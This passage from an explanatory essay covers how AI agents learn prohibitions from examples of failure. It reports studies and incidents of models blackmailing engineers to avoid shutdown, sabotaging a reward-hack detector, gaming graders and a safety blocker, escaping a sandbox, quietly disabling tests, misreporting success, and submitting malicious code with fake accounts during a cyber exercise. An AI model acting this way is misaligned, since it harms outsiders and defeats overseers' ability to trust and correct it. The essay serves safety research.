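where d is the visitation distribution of the learned policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here α is the weight on avoiding bad behavior and not the share of bad runs in a mixture.

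Moving away from something can make training unstable, as Jang and colleagues warned, but the pull toward the expert can prevent this. Each KL term contains the sum of d log d, which is convex (bowl-shaped), plus a part that is linear in d. Subtracting the weighted second term from the first leaves (1 − α) times the sum of d log d, plus a linear part. The objective is therefore concave if α is above 1, but if α is at most 1, it is convex and any minimum that training finds is the best one. This condition depends on the weights of the two terms, not on the number of expert and bad runs.

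Under this objective, bad runs can make the learned agent more cautious than the expert. In the two-action example, suppose the expert deletes 10% of the time, the bad policy deletes 80% of the time, and α is 0.5. If we leave out the constraints that link states over time, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to (expert's probability)² / (bad policy's probability). The learned agent then deletes only 0.3% of the time. This extra caution is useful if the expert's deletions were mistakes, but it causes false alarms if they were fine.

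Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets covering walking robots, robotic hands and kitchen tasks. Each dataset had one expert run, 10 or 25 bad runs, and a large unlabeled set. On a scale where an expert scores about 100 on most tasks, ContraDICE averaged 94 with the bad runs and 79 without them. SafeDICE averaged 19.5, though it had no expert run to learn from. On one of the hardest hand tasks, moving a ball to a target, the bad runs raised ContraDICE's score from 34.5 to 92.1.

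Most of the benefit came from very few failures. Hoang and colleagues varied the number of bad runs on eight tasks. With one expert run, ten bad runs were enough to reach the best performance on all eight. Without bad runs, the method needed three to five expert runs. The researchers estimate that two to five bad runs are about as useful as one expert run.

These results concern skill more than safety. The bad runs came from random, mediocre or otherwise imperfect policies, and Hoang and colleagues report task scores but no measure of safety. Unlike avoiding clumsiness, which tends to improve the score, obeying a safety rule can reduce it. In one of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the safe policy earned a reward of 8.3 and the unsafe one 21.9.

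*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses that conflict by replacing the failures with two kinds of demonstration, some safe but possibly inefficient and others skilled but possibly unsafe. The learner imitates the skilled runs as closely as it can while taking only actions that the safe runs cover. It needn't copy the safe runs' inefficiency, because how often they take each action doesn't matter. If a deletion command were new to a file agent, an agent trained on failures might allow it, but one trained this way would avoid it because no safe run had used it. Seo and colleagues report that DexDICE did substantially better than the alternatives in simulated tasks and on a real mobile robot that learned from human demonstrations.

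Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal version of DexDICE stays out of the unsafe region with high probability. The real system has to estimate which actions the safe runs cover, because in a continuous space two runs almost never match exactly. The agent may act unsafely if this estimate is too generous, and can't do much if it is too strict.

### Forgetting what the agent no longer sees

All of these methods learn from a fixed set of recordings. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes an additional problem for agents that continue to learn from their own experience. The agents in the paper learned from a memory of recent experience. As an agent got better at avoiding a catastrophe, fewer examples of it remained in memory. Further training then overwrote what the agent had learned about the danger,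 so it repeated the catastrophe and had to learn to avoid it again.

One method trains a separate "fear" model to predict whether a catastrophe is close, using a stored collection of dangerous and safe states. The agent loses reward when this model predicts danger. The method labels every state within a fixed number of steps before a catastrophe as dangerous, which is crude but doesn't require anyone to find the exact mistake.

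SafeMIL and OSIL avoid this form of forgetting because they draw bad runs from the stored set throughout training. A developer who keeps training a deployed file agent could do the same by including old failures in every round, even after the agent has stopped producing them.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to prevent all catastrophes during learning. A person watched an agent play Atari games for about four hours and blocked its catastrophic actions. The researchers then trained a classifier, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions and take over. It prevented every catastrophe when the forbidden behavior was simple, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In Road Runner, where the agent could score more points by deliberately losing a life, the blocker reduced these deaths but didn't eliminate them, because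 the agent found situations in which the blocker failed.

That kind of failure is hard to fix with a fixed log, because the agent learns to favor any forbidden action that earns reward and gets past the blocker. In effect, the agent's search selects for cases that are hard for the blocker to recognize.

Saunders and colleagues also concluded that their method would take too much human time in more complex environments. The time needed grows as catastrophes become rarer. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a person has to watch about a million actions to collect 100 examples. Companies now use learned blockers on deployed agents, such as the classifier that screens the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. Ordinary use of these agents supplies the actions, but examples of real failures are still scarce.

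### What simulators with known costs leave out

Simulators let researchers measure safety exactly, but they also remove several difficulties that a developer with a real log would face. In the tests of SafeMIL and OSIL, the researchers used the simulator's costs to choose the bad runs, which for SafeMIL came from the quarter of runs with the highest costs. Nobody had to notice the violations, and quiet violations were as easy to find as blatant ones of equal cost. OSIL's test with mislabeled runs replaced bad runs at random, which doesn't reproduce the bias of a log in which users report a lost thesis but overlook a lost settings file.

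The prohibitions also depended in simple ways on things the learner could observe, such as a joint's speed or the distance to a hazard, whereas a file agent's log may not show whether a backup existed.

Known costs also help researchers tune their methods, because they can try several settings in a simulator and measure the results. Hoang and colleagues used values of α from 0.2 to 0.8 on different tasks, and OSIL used different penalty weights for speed and navigation. A developer who can't measure the true cost of an agent's behavior has to choose a setting some other way, so SafeDICE's automatic choice of α is useful even though the method's results have been uneven.

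Average cost also treats many small violations as equivalent to one large one. That is reasonable for a robot that sometimes moves slightly too fast, but not for an agent that could do serious damage by erasing a production database once. To measure the worst outcomes, some of these studies also report the average cost of the worst 10% or 20% of runs. SafeMIL and OSIL were each tested on 250 runs per task, 50 from each of five trained policies. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs would have a 78% chance of not appearing in those 250.

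Finally, the training and test runs came from the same simulated task, with the same kinds of hazard and the same rule. A policy that avoids violations in new runs has done more than memorize the recorded ones, but it may not recognize a new way of breaking the rule.

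## Whether trained prohibitions hold in new situations

The controllers in those simulators faced the same hazards in testing as in training, but a language model can be used in settings that its safety training never covered. For example, its developer may have taught it not to deceive people in conversation, and a customer may then give it control of a company's servers.

### From conversation to action

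In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a pretrained model on documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that its tests appear to pass. They then gave it reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training runs where such tricks, known as *reward hacking*, earned the reward. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, a form of emergent misalignment. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

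The researchers next applied ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better, as did inoculation prompting, which reduced the broader misconduct by 75% to 90% even though the model kept cheating.

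In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, nearly all of which consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When they added tool descriptions to these training prompts, misconduct in agentic tests fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

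The closure algorithm would make this mistake too. It would keep "no tools available" as a condition if that were true of every failure it was given, just as it kept "more than a day old". A neural network doesn't run that algorithm, but how easily the problem was fixed suggests that the model's good behavior depended on an irrelevant feature of the training data. The developer of the file agent could vary such features, for instance by presenting the same forbidden deletion in a chat, a script and an overnight job.

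### Training on written rules

A developer can also give the model the rule itself, so that it doesn't have to infer one from cases. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known way of doing this:

1. Put the written rules in the prompt and have the model reason about them before it answers.
2. Keep the good answers, remove the rules from the prompts, and train the model on the reasoning and the answers. The model now has to recall the rules for itself.
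3. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a grader that can read the rules.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to follow rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

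The models did far more than memorize, but some serious failures remained, and the models often recognized that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Suppose a trained model never acts covertly when it recognizes a test, acts covertly 4% of the time when it doesn't, and recognizes 90% of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.4%, but its rate in real use, where there is no test, could be 4%. These numbers are invented, and the real gap could be much smaller, but the measured rate alone can't show how large it is.

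### Examples with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared examples and reasons more directly. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI system could reach its goal by doing something unethical, much like the scenarios in their tests. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical action. In another version, they told the model that wrote the responses to consider ethics and values, then removed that instruction before training. These responses more often explained why the model acted as it did.

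In a third, quite different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers and then rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants the model to have. The table shows average misconduct in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

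| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good actions in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good actions with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | not stated | 19% |

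Training on about 10,000 correct examples made surprisingly little difference on tests that closely resembled them. The explanation may be the same as for the five deletions. A model that leaves an incriminating email alone could be refusing to blackmail anyone or could have missed the opportunity, and its action would look the same. Including the model's reason in the example rules out many of the other explanations for its action.

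Reasons weren't the only thing that changed, though. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways. Without it, misconduct went back up to 19%, even though those answers were also advice about dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare good answers that differed only in whether they gave reasons. The comparison they did make still shows that the number of correct examples is a poor guide to how well a prohibition will generalize.

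Training on scenarios like the test also gave a misleading picture of progress, because it lowered misconduct on the test without improving the model's results on separate automated audits. Training on the advice dataset improved both. Anthropic had trained the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that imitated the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios.

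Developers can also teach a model principles before showing it any examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Anthropic has since proposed a separate stage of training, before demonstrations, on documents that explain the rules and the reasons for them. The argument is that demonstrations don't fully determine which general principle the model should learn.

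None of this has made agents reliable in all situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### The rule "avoid what the grader marks down"

Every failure that a developer penalizes breaks the developer's rule and also gets a low score from the grader. A model could therefore learn to avoid whatever it expects the grader to mark down, rather than what the rule forbids. More examples of failure can't rule this out, because the grader labels those too. If the grader makes mistakes, the wrong lesson fits the labels better than the intended one. For example, if the grader mislabels 2% of the file agent's deletions, the intended rule agrees with 98% of the labels, while a perfect prediction of the grader agrees with all of them.

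Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They point out that such a model acts the same as one that shares its developer's aims whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so to tell the two apart, they changed what a model believed.

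Researchers generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and the developer's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy does what the grader rewards in the documents it was trained on, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the leadership's.

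If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing. When the researchers stated preferences in a prompt instead, some models recognized a test and picked the answer they thought would look good. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users and the leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

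They then used it on versions of o3 that had received no safety training and were saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
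|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. In a wider set of 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though more strongly in some than in others. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

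These results don't establish how reward-seeking the released o3 was, since it did have safety training. They also come mainly from coding tasks, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning. But they describe a way for a prohibition to fail that testing on held-out failures wouldn't reveal. A file agent that had learned to avoid low scores would pass any test it believed was graded, but might still delete the thesis in an overnight job it believed nobody would check.

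Anthropic has seen signs of this in its own training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove these habits.

To find out how bad the problem could get, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of the company's public models. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes this as a plausible result of a real training run if the company had made no serious effort to prevent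 cheating. Anthropic also found that including safety environments in the training could substantially reduce reward-seeking.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model can also recognize that an action is forbidden and take it anyway. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a serious case in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. The model had internet access and was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or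 organizations in nine of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained what it did. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the attack.

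With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

The explicit order prevented the attack in 22 of 25 runs, whereas the facts that made the attack wrong had prevented none. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasize the three runs in which the order failed. Those are alarming, but the other 22 also matter for the question of generalization. The model could usually obey a prohibition that named the specific case, but it failed to apply a general prohibition on harming outsiders, even though it could classify the case correctly when asked. A file agent with the same weakness would agree that deleting the only copy of a thesis is harmful, but would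 still delete it unless someone had written "do not delete the thesis".

Five other models also attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in just three models.

One reason for the contradiction may be that a question makes a model consider something it would otherwise ignore. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 did address whether the maintainer was real, its arguments were often bad. It frequently cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed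 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favored going ahead with the attack. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it favored convenient conclusions over accurate ones.

The maintainer really was simulated in these replays, which makes the model's statements harder to judge than in the original incident. But Anthropic found both biased reasoning and recklessness in other incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 real coding sessions, also describes agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success each occurred in around 2% of those sessions.

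Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it stopped before doing so, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
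| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to make the attack work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well have attacked.

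Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 comes from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often.

### How widely current models differ

Attack rates in the same exercises ranged from 0% to 60%, so frequent attacks are not an unavoidable property of current models. However, a low rate in one set of tests doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver malicious code in only 7% of AISI's exercises, but it did badly in tests of cheating, a more ordinary kind of forbidden behavior. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation organization METR caught it using intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often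 in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Earlier in 2026, AISI found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

GPT-6 Astra's results also depended on the test. It took no destructive actions in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, but it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's exercises. In 89% of those exercises, it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed that the targets were real, which could explain part of the difference, but the attacks still broke the limits of the exercise.

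### What secret training data conceals

Developers don't publish their models' training data, so an outside tester can't know which situations are new to a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate would have looked like evidence that a prohibition had generalized well if Anthropic hadn't disclosed that it had trained the model on imitations of the test.

For the same reason, these tests can't show how many examples of failure a model needs to learn a prohibition. Even if Mythos 5.1 does behave better than Mythos 5, an outsider can't tell whether the improvement came from more examples of such attacks, better examples, a written rule, or fewer training tasks that rewarded cheating. The cause of any single failure is just as uncertain. Mythos 5 may never have trained on a case like the maintainer's, or it may have trained on many and then learned from other tasks that finishing the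 job mattered more. Järviniemi and colleagues favor an explanation of the second kind, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and that a firmer answer would require details of the training.

Researchers inside a company can learn more by starting from one model and changing one dataset at a time, as Kutasov and colleagues did. But their model, Claude Sonnet 4, had already had extensive safety training with an unknown number of examples. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of adding 10,000 more, not how many it would take to teach the prohibition from scratch.
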